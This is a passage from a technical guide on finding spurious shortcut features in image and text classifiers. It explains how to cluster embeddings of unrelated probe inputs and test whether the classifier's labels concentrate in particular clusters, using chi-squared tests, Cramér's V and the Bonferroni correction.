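The paper's main measure is how often a classifier assigns a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a real hummingbird than to a feeder. A score of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 means it does so half the time. The network used to find the 100 features had an average score of 0.630 across them. A ViT-B, a more recent type of network, averaged 0.850, or 0.917 if it had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes. The additional classes include some of the spurious features, such as feeders, so training on them rewards a network for distinguishing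 feeders from hummingbirds.

A classifier can get a high score and still give the wrong labels. For "quill", where the spurious feature is handwritten text, one network scored 0.93 but still labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill". Its score was high because it was slightly less confident about the handwriting than about real quills. A table of labels would have shown the problem.

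A high share of such labels is partly a result of how the photographs were selected, because each entered the dataset only if at least two of four classifiers had already given it the label in question. Neuhaus and colleagues ran one small check without this filter. For each of three classes, they collected ten pictures of the spurious feature without consulting any network, then classified them with the network they had used to find the features. It labelled six of ten feeders "hummingbird", eight of ten pictures of canals and buildings "gondola" and seven of ten flags "flagpole". With 1,000 possible labels, 21 out of 30 is far more than chance would produce, but thirty pictures are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

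Like Ming and colleagues, Neuhaus and colleagues knew or suspected the feature before they chose the pictures. Both sets of results therefore support the premise of the clustering test, but they don't show that clustering a general set of photographs would have revealed the feeders.

### Generated images

An image generator can supply scenes that are rare in existing collections and independently vary features that usually occur together. For example, a tester could generate brown rivers, indoor pools and lakes seen from above, so that a cluster of water scenes would have little in common except the water.

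A language model can generate the list of scenes. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding spurious cues in models that process both images and text, asks GPT-4 for objects and background elements that often appear in pictures of a class. It then asks whether each one can exist without the class, whether it is part of the class, and whether nearly all examples of it include the class. A lake passes all three checks for "waterbird", but a beak fails because it is part of the bird. The drawback is that the list reflects what people commonly associate with a class, so it would probably include reeds and boats for waterbirds but not a particular photographer's signature.

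Generators also learn correlations from their training data. A generator trained on many pictures of lakes with ducks may add a duck when the prompt mentions only a lake, so generated pictures need the same screening as photographs. Generated pictures may also share faint traces of the generator, and a classifier could respond to these traces even though photographs don't have them.

The tester should not use the classifier under test to guide the generation. Neuhaus and colleagues did so for a different purpose, altering photographs with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. At each step they pushed the image towards a suspected feature and a higher probability of the target class, while keeping it close to the original. This added graffiti to a picture without adding a freight car, and the classifier changed its label to "freight car". The experiment is good evidence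 that graffiti affects that classifier. However, the procedure searches for images that receive the target label, so using them as probe inputs would guarantee a cluster with one dominant label.

### Passages for text classifiers

For a text classifier, the equivalent probe is a passage on another subject. A search found no experiment that clusters such passages and compares their labels, so the reasoning here is by analogy with images. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, instead searches the training data for attributes that change the probability of a label, then tests which of them the classifier uses. The first step isn't possible for someone who has only the finished classifier.

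Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative". The core feature is a favourable or unfavourable opinion, so the probe passages have to be neutral as well as unrelated to film reviews. Recipes, bus timetables and instruction manuals are unrelated, but a recipe that promises a delicious result contains a favourable opinion.

The probe inputs also have to contain the kinds of features the classifier might have picked up, such as numbers, names, exclamation marks, unusual lengths or leftover website formatting. If negative reviews in the training data often quoted a low score out of ten, the classifier might tend to label a timetable full of small numbers "negative". Encyclopaedia articles would probably not reveal this, because their style is too uniform.

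Some text classifiers, like the one in the pneumonia example, have a label that covers everything else. A spam filter can reasonably label a neutral passage "not spam", so only the groups it labels "spam" are worth examining. No passages are suitable for the classifier of code and prose described earlier.

### Preparing the set

The first task is to remove pictures that contain any of the classes. For Spurious ImageNet, two people sorted candidate pictures into those that contained the class, those that showed only the spurious feature, and those too far from either to be useful. A picture entered the dataset only if both people said it showed only the spurious feature. The clustering test can likewise require both people to agree that the class is absent, but it should keep pictures that seem irrelevant, since nobody knows yet which features matter. The screeners should not see the classifier's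 labels, because they might look harder for hidden birds in pictures labelled "waterbird" and so change the label shares the test measures.

Screening should remove core features and keep features that merely accompany the class. A tester who removed everything associated with birds would also remove the shortcuts. Using an automatic bird detector carries a similar risk, because a detector that has learned to associate water with birds may discard water scenes that contain no birds.

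A few missed birds do little harm if the clusters are large. In the invented example from the previous section, the classifier labelled 170 of 200 water scenes "waterbird", or 85%. If ten of those 170 turned out to contain a duck, removing them would leave 160 of 190, or 84%. So it is reasonable to screen a large set quickly and then recheck the flagged clusters more carefully.

Mixing sources makes the set more likely to contain the shortcut, but only if the sources overlap in subject. Dalal and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could tell from an image which benchmark collection it belonged to. If all the water scenes come from one website and all the kitchens from another, a difference in labels might reflect how each site compresses its pictures. Each source should therefore supply several kinds of scene, with each kind drawn from several sources. Recording the source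 of every input lets you check this later.

Near-duplicates can make a cluster look more convincing than it is. Fifty frames from one video of a harbour count as fifty inputs in the table but provide little more information than a single frame. They also lie close together in almost any embedding, so they are likely to form their own cluster with a single label. Software for detecting copied images can find most of them. Neuhaus and colleagues used a copy-detection distance, among other measures, to compare groups of training images, but warned that such distances may mean little for images that are not close copies. The tester should therefore use these distances to remove near-duplicates, not to judge how varied the set is. The number of inputs needed after that depends on the statistics and the number of clusters.

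Finally, the inputs should have the format the classifier expects, with the same size, colour range and other processing as its training images. Dalal and colleagues applied each network's standard processing to both whole pictures and pieces. The format should also be the same across the probe set, so that pictures don't cluster simply because they are sharp or blurred, or colour or greyscale. But standardising can remove the shortcut. Cropping an X-ray to its centre may cut off the metal token, and smoothing may erase the faint traces that let a network identify a person from a blank piece of wall. If the tester suspects such a feature, it is better to leave it in, vary it on purpose and record which inputs have it.

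## Choosing the embedding and the clustering method

The easiest embedding to cluster is the one that enters the classifier's final layer, because the classifier computes it anyway. But the label depends on that embedding alone. With the weight lists w_k as the rows of a matrix W and the constants b_k in a list b,

label = the position of the largest entry of Wz + b

Two inputs with the same embedding z always get the same label, and two inputs with similar embeddings usually do. A clustering algorithm groups inputs with similar embeddings, so each cluster tends to have one label even if the classifier has no shortcut.

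### A network that has learned nothing

Suppose a network's embedding has only two entries, z₁ and z₂, and someone runs the network on 1,000 photographs without birds. The embeddings spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1 in both directions, so they form no natural groups. A clustering algorithm required to produce four clusters can still cut the square into quarters, with 250 photographs in each. The network's weights are random and happen to give "waterbird" the score z₁ + z₂ and "landbird" the score 0.

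| Cluster | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ both positive | 0 | 250 |
| z₁ positive, z₂ negative | 125 | 125 |
| z₁ negative, z₂ positive | 125 | 125 |
| z₁ and z₂ both negative | 250 | 0 |

This network is untrained, so it cannot have learned a shortcut. It labels half of all the photographs "waterbird", yet it gives that label to every photograph in one cluster and to none in another. Other weights would give much the same result, because the boundary between the two labels is a straight line through the centre of the square. Any such line crosses at most two of the quarters, so at least two clusters always have a single label.

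Detecting a shortcut requires a comparison other than shuffling the labels, such as one with a reference network. Shuffling tests only whether the labels are related to the embeddings, and they were already known to be. If the 1,000 labels were randomly reassigned to the photographs, a cluster of 250 would contain about 125 "waterbird" labels, give or take 7. The real count of 250 is far outside that range, so the test would flag the cluster without showing that the network uses a shortcut.

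The effect can be weaker when the embeddings have thousands of entries instead of two. If they vary equally in many directions, most of the differences between clusters have little to do with the label. Training tends to strengthen the effect by pushing the classes apart. In an example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a small network learned to tell cats from automobiles. In a two-dimensional map of its embeddings, a picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class 78% of the time after training, compared with about 62% before. These figures are based on the pictures' true classes. The network's own labels depend more directly on the embedding, even before training.

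In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) measured how well clusters predict a network's own labels. They trained a classifier to recognise five types of hair, clustered the embeddings at several of its layers, and then trained a second model to predict the classifier's label from the cluster numbers alone. With five clusters at the final layer alone, the second model matched the classifier's label 71% of the time. With fifteen clusters at that layer and the earlier layers included, it matched about 90% of the time.

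Untrained networks do not always produce such a table, because the boundary may not pass through the data. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed pictures of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. Networks of one common design usually gave nearly all the pictures the same label, while those of another design usually split them about evenly. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each label's average score is itself random, so one label can start with a large advantage even if all the constants are zero. If a network gives every input the same label, every row of its table matches the baseline. Matching rows from an untrained network are therefore weak evidence that the clustering is free of the problem.

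### Which embedding to cluster

Despite this problem, the last layer is useful because a classifier has to represent any feature it relies on. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) examined a classifier that separated blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Its last-layer embeddings formed two regions, one for each class. Within the non-blond region, bearded people and young people formed separate groups, although the training labels included neither age nor beards. Clustering tended to recover these groups. The last layer can therefore contain structure beyond the labels, some of which follows spurious features.

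Earlier layers weaken the dependence on the label but do not remove it. The label is still a function of what those layers compute, but the boundary between labels can be highly curved there, so a compact cluster is more likely to contain both labels. In Kroeger and Bindschaedler's experiment, clusters from the intermediate layers alone still predicted the classifier's label 78% of the time. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) notes that early layers often capture features shared by several classes, while deeper layers contain more class-specific information. An early layer may therefore group pictures by colour or texture and fail to group harbours that look different. The best depth varies between networks. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) tested how well clusters recovered kinds of object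 that the training labels had lumped together. The match was best at the end of the network in a ResNet-50, but at the first of three fully connected layers in the older VGG-16.

With an independent encoder, the classifier's weights play no part in forming the clusters. If harbours form a cluster and the classifier labels nearly all of them "waterbird", the way the clusters were made does not explain the result. A common choice is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. However, developers often build a classifier by further training an existing network, and if the tester uses that same network as the encoder, the two embeddings may still be closely related.

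The main risk is that the embedding leaves out the cue the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "horse" when, and only when, it has a faint watermark, and 100 of 1,000 probe inputs have the watermark. If the embedding captures only the scene, clustering might produce ten groups of 100 pictures, each with ten watermarked pictures. Every row of the table would then show 10% "horse", the same as the baseline, even though the watermark alone determines the label.

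Encoders do register some faint cues. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the similarity of two images in widely used encoders depends partly on how the files were compressed and which camera took the pictures. An encoder is therefore less likely to miss a cue of this kind, but some clusters may reflect the source of the pictures rather than their content. One precaution is to repeat the clustering with a different encoder. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), which presents a method for finding groups of images that a classifier gets wrong, reports a similar check. Its main experiments use one version of CLIP, and further experiments use another version or a network trained on ImageNet.

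Studies of classifier errors give some evidence on which embedding works better. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) created classifiers that did badly on a known group of images and measured how well a clustering method recovered the group. They took the ten images most strongly assigned to a cluster and calculated the share that belonged to the group. On ordinary photographs, clustering with CLIP or another independent encoder scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than clustering with the classifier's own last layer. The gap was much smaller when the errors came from a correlation in the training data, as they do with a shortcut. They explain this by noting that a classifier that relies on a correlated feature probably represents it.

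The advantage of independent encoders also depends on the images. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on simple synthetic pictures with planted groups of errors. The two methods that used the classifier's own embedding found 88% and 79% of the groups, while Domino, which uses CLIP, found 64%. On real photographs, Domino found 38%, and the other two found 48% and 14%. The methods also differ in other ways, but further experiments traced part of the change to CLIP, perhaps because it was trained on similar photographs. For X-rays, an encoder trained on medical images is therefore a safer choice than one trained on pictures from the web.

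Since each embedding can miss something, a tester with access to the network's internals can cluster in both and make a table for each. Label concentration in the independent encoder's clusters is the stronger evidence. If it appears only in the classifier's own clusters, the cause may be the dependence described above or a cue that the encoder does not capture. The tester can then look for a feature that the pictures in those clusters share, such as a watermark, and count how often it occurs in the rest of the probe set.

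If the classifier has two labels, the tester can also subtract from each embedding, before clustering, its component along w₁ − w₂, the direction that separates the labels. In the square example, this removes the effect completely, so both labels are equally common everywhere. In a real network, other directions vary together with the one removed, so part of the effect would probably remain. The subtraction might also remove some of the signal of a real shortcut.

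### How the clustering algorithms work

The most common algorithm is k-means. The tester chooses the number of clusters K, and the algorithm looks for clusters that make

J = Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖z_i − μ_c‖²

as small as possible. Here μ_c is the centre of cluster c, meaning the average of its embeddings, and ‖z_i − μ_c‖ is the distance from input i to that centre. The steps are:

1. Pick K starting centres.
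2. Assign each input to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the inputs assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no input changes cluster.

No step can increase J, so the process always stops, but it may stop at a poor answer. For example, suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high. The best two clusters are the left pair and the right pair, with J = 1. If the starting centres are the midpoints of the top and bottom edges, the algorithm immediately stops with the top pair and the bottom pair as its clusters, with J = 16. The usual remedy is to run it from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used ten starts, with a rule that spreads out the starting centres. Because J depends only on distances to a centre, k-means tends to produce compact, rounded clusters and may cut a long,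 thin group into pieces.

Hierarchical clustering builds a tree. Each input starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left. In Ward's version, it always merges the pair that increases J the least. For clusters a and b with n_a and n_b members, the increase is

(n_a n_b / (n_a + n_b)) ‖μ_a − μ_b‖²

Nguyen and Kornblith chose Ward's method, which builds a tree by merging clusters, after comparing it with k-means and other ways of merging. Cutting the tree at different heights gives different numbers of clusters, so the tester can see that "water scenes" splits into "harbours" and "rivers" without running the algorithm again. The method has no random starts, so the same data always give the same tree. However, it never undoes a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

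Spectral clustering can find curved or elongated groups. It first links each input to its nearest neighbours and records the links in a matrix A, with A_ij = 1 if inputs i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. It then forms the matrix L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix containing each input's number of links, and finds the K eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each input's entries in these eigenvectors become its new coordinates, and k-means on those coordinates gives the clusters. If the inputs fall into K groups with no links between them, all members of a group get the same new coordinates, whatever the group's original shape.

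Density-based clustering does not require the tester to set the number of clusters in advance. In DBSCAN, the best-known version, the tester chooses a radius ε and a minimum count m. An input with at least m inputs within distance ε is a core point. The algorithm puts core points within ε of each other in the same cluster, adds other inputs within ε of a core point, and leaves the rest unassigned. DBSCAN suits data with a few tight groups and many scattered inputs, but a single radius works badly if some groups are much denser than others.

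The tester should keep the unassigned inputs in the table as a separate row. If they were dropped, the baseline label distribution would describe a different set of pictures, and the results would no longer cover the whole probe set. The tester should interpret this row cautiously, though, because its inputs may not resemble one another. If the classifier gives most of them the same label, that label may be its default class.

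Any of these algorithms is practical for a few thousand probe inputs, but speed matters for larger sets. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose k-means partly because the alternatives were too slow for a large network trained on ImageNet, so their choice is little evidence of which algorithm finds better groups. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), which describes how to train networks by clustering their own embeddings, reports that the choice of algorithm made little difference in preliminary results.

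Domino and PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' method, were built for finding errors and need a change before they can be used here. Both use a Gaussian mixture, which gives each input a probability of belonging to each of several bell-shaped clusters. Domino also fits the clusters to the classifier's predictions, and PlaneSpot adds the classifier's confidence as an extra coordinate. This information helps them find groups of errors, but in the clustering test it would create label concentration by design. The tester should set its weight to zero, which both methods allow.

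### Scaling, dimensions and the number of clusters

All these algorithms use distances, which depend on the scale of each entry in the embedding. If one entry ranges from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1, the clusters will mostly reflect that entry. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation across inputs gives all entries equal influence. This can bring out a faint cue, but it also amplifies entries that contain mostly noise. Another option is to divide each embedding by its length. The squared distance between two embeddings a and b then becomes 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the clusters depend on the embeddings' directions and not their original lengths. Nguyen and Kornblith found that dividing by length improved their clusters.

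When an embedding has thousands of entries, many small irrelevant differences can add up and hide a relevant one. Principal component analysis reduces the number of entries by keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Domino uses it to keep 128 directions. But a watermark found in only a few pictures contributes little to the total variation, so its direction may be discarded. PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's embedding to two dimensions with a method that tries to keep neighbours together. It did as well as or better than most of its competitors, but Plumb and colleagues attribute many of the failures of all four methods to merging separate groups of errors. In two-dimensional maps of large collections, they could see several known problem groups as small clusters or odd shapes that a standard algorithm would probably not isolate, so it is worth looking at such a map as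 well as clustering it.

The number of clusters involves a similar trade-off. With too few, opposite patterns can nearly cancel out. In the earlier invented example, the classifier labelled 170 of 200 water scenes and 50 of 250 forests "waterbird". If the algorithm merged the two into one cluster of outdoor scenes, the share labelled "waterbird" would be 220 of 450, or 49%, not far from the baseline of 40%. With too many, each cluster contains so few inputs that chance alone can produce large differences.

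One guide is the silhouette score, which compares an input's average distance to its own cluster, d_own, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, d_near:

(d_near − d_own) / max(d_near, d_own)

An input's silhouette score is close to 1 if the input is well inside its cluster, about 0 if it is on a border and negative if it is closer to another cluster. The tester can calculate the average score for several values of K and choose the K with the highest average. For Gaussian mixtures, Plumb and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises each extra cluster.

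Neither guide uses the labels, and it is essential that they don't. Kroeger and Bindschaedler instead increased K until the clusters stopped getting much better at predicting the classifier's output. That suits their aim of summarising how a network behaves, but here it would select the clustering in which the labels are most concentrated.

There may be no single best value of K. Plumb and colleagues found two settings of one method that performed almost equally on average but differed considerably in which kinds of error they found. A reasonable approach is to fix a few values, such as 10, 30 and 100, before looking at the labels, and report the results for all of them.

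### Checking that the clusters are stable

An algorithm always returns clusters, even from the evenly filled square. To find out whether they reflect more than a lucky start, the tester can run the algorithm again with a new random seed and compare the results. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison has to use pairs of inputs. Two clusterings agree on a pair if both put the two inputs together or both keep them apart. The Rand index R is the share of pairs on which they agree, and the adjusted Rand index corrects it for chance:

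(R − R_chance) / (1 − R_chance)

where R_chance is the agreement expected if the inputs were assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. The result is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose one run divides six inputs into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, so that only input 3 has moved. The runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, which gives an R of 0.67. Chance alone would give an R of 0.51, so the adjusted index is only 0.32.

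Changing the seed tests the algorithm but doesn't show how much the clusters depend on particular pictures. To measure that, the tester can cluster a random 80% of the probe inputs, compare the result with the original clustering on the inputs that both include, and repeat this perhaps 50 times with new draws. A score for the whole clustering can hide an unstable cluster among many stable ones, so the tester should check each flagged cluster separately. This means finding the new cluster that overlaps with it most in each repeat, then dividing the number of inputs they share by the number that belong to either. A cluster of harbours that keeps an overlap of 0.9 is a much better lead than one that falls to 0.3. The tester should also recalculate the label shares, because a cluster can keep most of its members while losing the few that made it stand out.

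When Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network design on the same data several times, the clusters matched the true kinds of object about equally well each time, but at most layers the runs grouped the images very differently. This doesn't matter to a tester who examines only one finished classifier. It does complicate any row-by-row comparison of two networks, because clusters from their embeddings may have no clear counterparts. Clusters from an independent encoder avoid this problem because they stay the same whichever classifier supplies the labels.

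Stability also does not rule out the problem with the last layer. If a network's embeddings form two distant groups on opposite sides of the decision boundary, clustering will find both groups with every seed and resample, and each group will have a single label.

### Two studies that cluster labelled data

Researchers have used clustering to find shortcuts in images that do show a classifier's classes. Nguyen and Kornblith describe work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on a network trained on chest X-rays. Clustering the network's embeddings revealed a large group of collapsed-lung cases with chest drains. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition, so a classifier that detects the drain is of no use for diagnosis.

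In *UDIS*, Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a procedure. They take the last-layer embeddings of the test images, build a tree with Ward's method and use the silhouette score to decide where to cut it, keeping clusters of 5 to 100 images. They then show the developer every cluster on which the classifier's accuracy is below two-thirds of its overall accuracy. Heatmaps help the developer interpret each cluster.

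In one experiment, they altered the training data so that black hair was correlated with smiling. The resulting classifier was 93% accurate at recognising smiles, but in the top clusters the heatmaps centred on the area around the hair. They also examined a classifier that lists the objects in everyday photographs. Among the pictures it had labelled "cup", the top cluster consisted of pictures with screens, many of which contained no cup. It also often labelled pictures of teddy bears "bed" when there was no bed.

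Those last two findings are close to what the clustering test looks for, because a screen without a cup is an unrelated input for the label "cup". The method also avoids the problem with last-layer embeddings, because it clusters the pictures given each label separately. It then ranks the clusters by errors, which requires true labels. On a set of photographs without birds, both "waterbird" and "landbird" are always wrong, so every cluster has an accuracy of zero and the ranking is useless. Krishnakumar and colleagues point out that their method finds only correlations that reduce accuracy, and that some of the failures it finds have nothing to do with bias.

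In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether clusters follow a planted shortcut. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a coloured patch added. The patch was red for a cat and blue for a dog with 90% probability. The network was 96.5% accurate on test pictures with the same pattern but only 54% accurate when the colours were random, so it relied almost entirely on the patch.

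They then ran k-means separately at four layers, with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters. An input's path is the list of clusters it falls into, one for each layer. Three paths covered almost all of the 10,000 pictures.

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 5 other |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | a mixture |

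The algorithm separated the red from the blue almost perfectly without any information about the patches. Kroeger and Bindschaedler computed the purity of each path, which is the share of its pictures that belong to its most common class, and averaged it over the paths, weighted by size. The average was 0.96 on the pictures with the original pattern and 0.54 with random patch colours, where the minimum possible with two classes is 0.5.

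The purity appears to be calculated from the pictures' true classes rather than the network's labels, and both values are close to the network's accuracy in the same condition. A simple explanation is that the clusters followed the patch colour both times. Once the colours were random, the patch no longer indicated the animal, so a cluster of pictures with red patches contained similar numbers of cats and dogs. The network may still have labelled nearly all of them "cat". The drop from 0.96 to 0.54 therefore shows that the clusters tracked the patch instead of the animal, but it does not measure label concentration.

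### What carries over to unrelated inputs

A classifier's own embedding can group pictures by a shortcut that nobody has labelled, which is the most useful result for the clustering test. But the evidence comes from easy cases. Kroeger and Bindschaedler's patch was conspicuous and decided almost every prediction, so a weaker shortcut might not determine the clusters.

The purity comparison does not carry over to unrelated inputs. A photograph of a kitchen has no true class in a cat-and-dog task, so a tester could only measure purity by the labels the network gives. Purity measured this way would tend to be high at the last layer with or without a shortcut. It could also stay high if the tester randomised the patch colours, because the network would still label each picture by its patch.

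A classifier's embedding also may not separate unrelated pictures into meaningful groups. Nguyen and Kornblith got encouraging results when they took networks trained on ImageNet or parts of it and clustered the last-layer embeddings of pictures from four other collections. The clusters largely matched the categories of flowers, pets and land seen from above, although ImageNet has little in common with the flowers and the aerial pictures. The match was much worse for 196 models of car, which differ only in detail. A classifier with just two labels may also learn less varied features than these networks did. Before looking at any labels, a tester can check whether the groups are meaningful by opening a few clusters and seeing whether the pictures in each have anything in common.

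## Testing whether labels concentrate in clusters

Once the clusters are fixed, the tester counts how many inputs in each cluster received each label. Each label's share will vary somewhat between clusters even if the clusters have nothing to do with the labels, because each cluster is a limited sample of pictures. A statistical test compares this variation with what would be expected under a null hypothesis, which states precisely how the labels would be distributed if nothing of interest were going on. The p-value is the probability of getting counts at least as uneven as the observed ones if the null hypothesis is true. A result is called significant if its p-value is below a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05.

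The classifier gives the same photograph the same label every time, so the randomness comes from which photographs the tester drew for the probe set. A null hypothesis about kitchens is therefore a claim about the larger population of kitchen photographs from which the tester drew a few.

### Equal shares or the baseline

The null hypothesis could be that every label is equally likely in each cluster, or that each cluster follows the baseline label distribution. In the invented example, the classifier labelled 600 of 1,000 birdless photographs "landbird" and 400 "waterbird". The expected split in every cluster is 50/50 under the first hypothesis and 60/40 under the second.

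The choice matters for cluster C, the kitchens, where the classifier gave 96 "landbird" labels and 54 "waterbird" labels. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures how far such counts are from the expected ones:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

| Null hypothesis | Expected landbird | Expected waterbird | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 75 | 75 | 11.8 | 0.0006 |
| Baseline | 90 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

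The classifier labels more than an equal share of the whole probe set "landbird", perhaps only because most of its training pictures showed landbirds. The kitchens show little beyond this overall tendency, but they look highly suspicious under the equal-shares hypothesis. The baseline hypothesis therefore gives the more useful answer.

In an introduction to the chi-squared test for clinical researchers, McHugh makes the same point with a vaccine trial. Most employees stayed healthy whether or not they received the vaccine, so dividing the total equally among the possible outcomes would give the wrong expected counts. *UNMASK*, the method for text classifiers, also compares with the baseline. It defines a correlation as spurious when a label's probability given some attribute differs from its overall probability.

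Testing against the baseline can't reveal a shortcut that nearly every probe picture contains, so the tester should report the baseline label distribution as well as the departures from it.

### Measuring the whole table

To test all the clusters together, the tester calculates an expected count for each cell of the table. For cluster c and label k, it is

E_ck = n_c × n_k / N

where n_c is the size of the cluster, n_k is the total number of inputs with that label, and N is the size of the probe set. Adding (observed − expected)² / expected over all the cells gives χ² for the table.

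| Cluster | Expected landbird | Expected waterbird | Observed minus expected landbird | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (water scenes) | 120 | 80 | −90 | 168.75 |
| B (forests) | 150 | 100 | +50 | 41.67 |
| C (kitchens) | 90 | 60 | +6 | 1.00 |
| D (streets) | 180 | 120 | +24 | 8.00 |
| E (plain backgrounds) | 60 | 40 | +10 | 4.17 |

The total is 223.6. Whether that is large depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. A table with r rows and k columns has (r − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, so this one has 4. If the null hypothesis were true, χ² would average about 4 and exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. The p-value for 223.6 is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷.

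This shows that the labels are related to the clusters, but it says little about how strongly. With ten times as many photographs and the same shares in every cluster, χ² would be ten times as large. Cramér's V removes the dependence on sample size:

V = √( χ² / (N × min(r − 1, k − 1)) )

V is 0 if every cluster has the same label shares. With two labels, it reaches 1 if each cluster contains only one label. Here it is √(223.6 / 1,000), or 0.47.

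*Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) describes the same calculation for clusters of mathematics problems and their subject categories. The χ² was 10,995.84, nearly fifty times the value in the invented example, but V was 0.494, almost the same as in that example.

V has no natural cutoff above which it counts as large. *Investigating identification disparities in forensic anthropology casework* uses a common convention in which values from 0.10 to 0.30 are small, those from 0.30 to 0.50 are medium and higher values are large. The same paper warns that such thresholds are fairly arbitrary without comparable studies, and the clustering test has no comparable studies.

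V can also be low when a small cluster has an extreme label share. Suppose the classifier labelled all 20 pictures in one cluster "waterbird" and its labels for the other 980 pictures showed no pattern. V for the whole table would be only about 0.17, even though that cluster might be what the tester was looking for.

Mutual information is another measure of strength. It is the average amount by which knowing an input's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label, measured in bits:

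I = Σ (n_ck / N) × log₂( n_ck × N / (n_c × n_k) )

For the invented table, I is about 0.17 bits. A 60/40 split between two labels has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, so knowing the cluster removes about 17% of the uncertainty. The water scenes account for roughly three quarters of this reduction.

Mutual information can't be negative, so chance variation always raises it. In a table with five clusters, two labels and 1,000 inputs, chance adds only about 0.003 bits on average. With 100 clusters and ten labels, it adds more than half a bit for the same number of inputs. The tester should therefore compare the measured value with the values random labels would produce.

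### Testing each cluster

The test of the whole table doesn't identify which clusters are responsible for a significant result. To find them, the tester can treat the baseline as known and test each row's contribution to χ² separately. With two labels, each of these tests has one degree of freedom.

Testing several clusters increases the risk of a false alarm. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with five clusters a p-value must be below 0.01 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

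| Cluster | Labelled "landbird" | p-value | Significant at 0.01 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (water scenes) | 15% | below 10⁻³⁷ | yes | 14.0 |
| B (forests) | 80% | 10⁻¹⁰ | yes | 3.5 |
| C (kitchens) | 64% | 0.32 | no | 1.2 |
| D (streets) | 68% | 0.005 | yes | 1.6 |
| E (plain backgrounds) | 70% | 0.04 | no | 1.6 |

The odds ratio in the last column measures the size of the effect. For the label that is more common in the cluster than in the baseline, it equals the odds inside the cluster divided by the odds outside. For the water scenes, the odds of "waterbird" are 170 to 30 inside and 230 to 570 outside, which gives a ratio of 14.

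The streets are significant even though their "landbird" share is only 68%, against a baseline of 60%. The plain backgrounds are not significant, although their share is further from the baseline and their odds ratio is the same. This is because there are 300 streets and only 100 plain backgrounds. A p-value depends on both the size of a departure and the number of inputs, so the tester also needs an effect size to judge how large the departure is.

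To pass in *UNMASK*, a feature needs a small p-value after correction, an odds ratio above a set minimum and enough examples, and it must pass again on a separate part of the data. With a minimum odds ratio of 2, only the water scenes and forests would remain in the invented example. A tester can also repeat the test on new data by collecting more probe inputs, assigning each to the nearest existing cluster and recalculating the label shares.

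The result for the streets has a further weakness, because the water scenes lower the baseline. The classifier labelled 570 of the 800 other pictures (71%) "landbird", and the rate for the streets is slightly below that. The kitchens, streets and plain backgrounds also don't differ significantly from one another (χ² = 1.1 on 2 degrees of freedom, p = 0.57).

The baseline depends on which images the tester collected. If the probe set had contained 600 water scenes instead of 200, with the same label shares, the overall share of "landbird" would have been 47%. The kitchens' share of 64% would then have been highly significant (χ² = 17.1), even though the classifier and the kitchen pictures were the same.

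One remedy is to set aside the most extreme cluster, recalculate the baseline from the rest and test again. In the invented example, this leaves the forests as the only other significant cluster. The p-values from later rounds are only a rough guide, since the earlier results determined which clusters remained.

### How many tests to correct for

If the tester tries several numbers of clusters, the correction has to cover the tests from all of them. Clustering the inputs into 10, 30 and then 100 clusters gives 140 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 0.0004.

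Counting too many tests makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. If a cluster has too many "landbird" labels, it must have too few "waterbird" labels, so testing both labels in five clusters gives only five distinct tests, and dividing the significance threshold by ten is too strict. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021), which is about detecting changes in a classifier's data, points out this duplication and notes that Bonferroni is generally too cautious when tests depend on one another.

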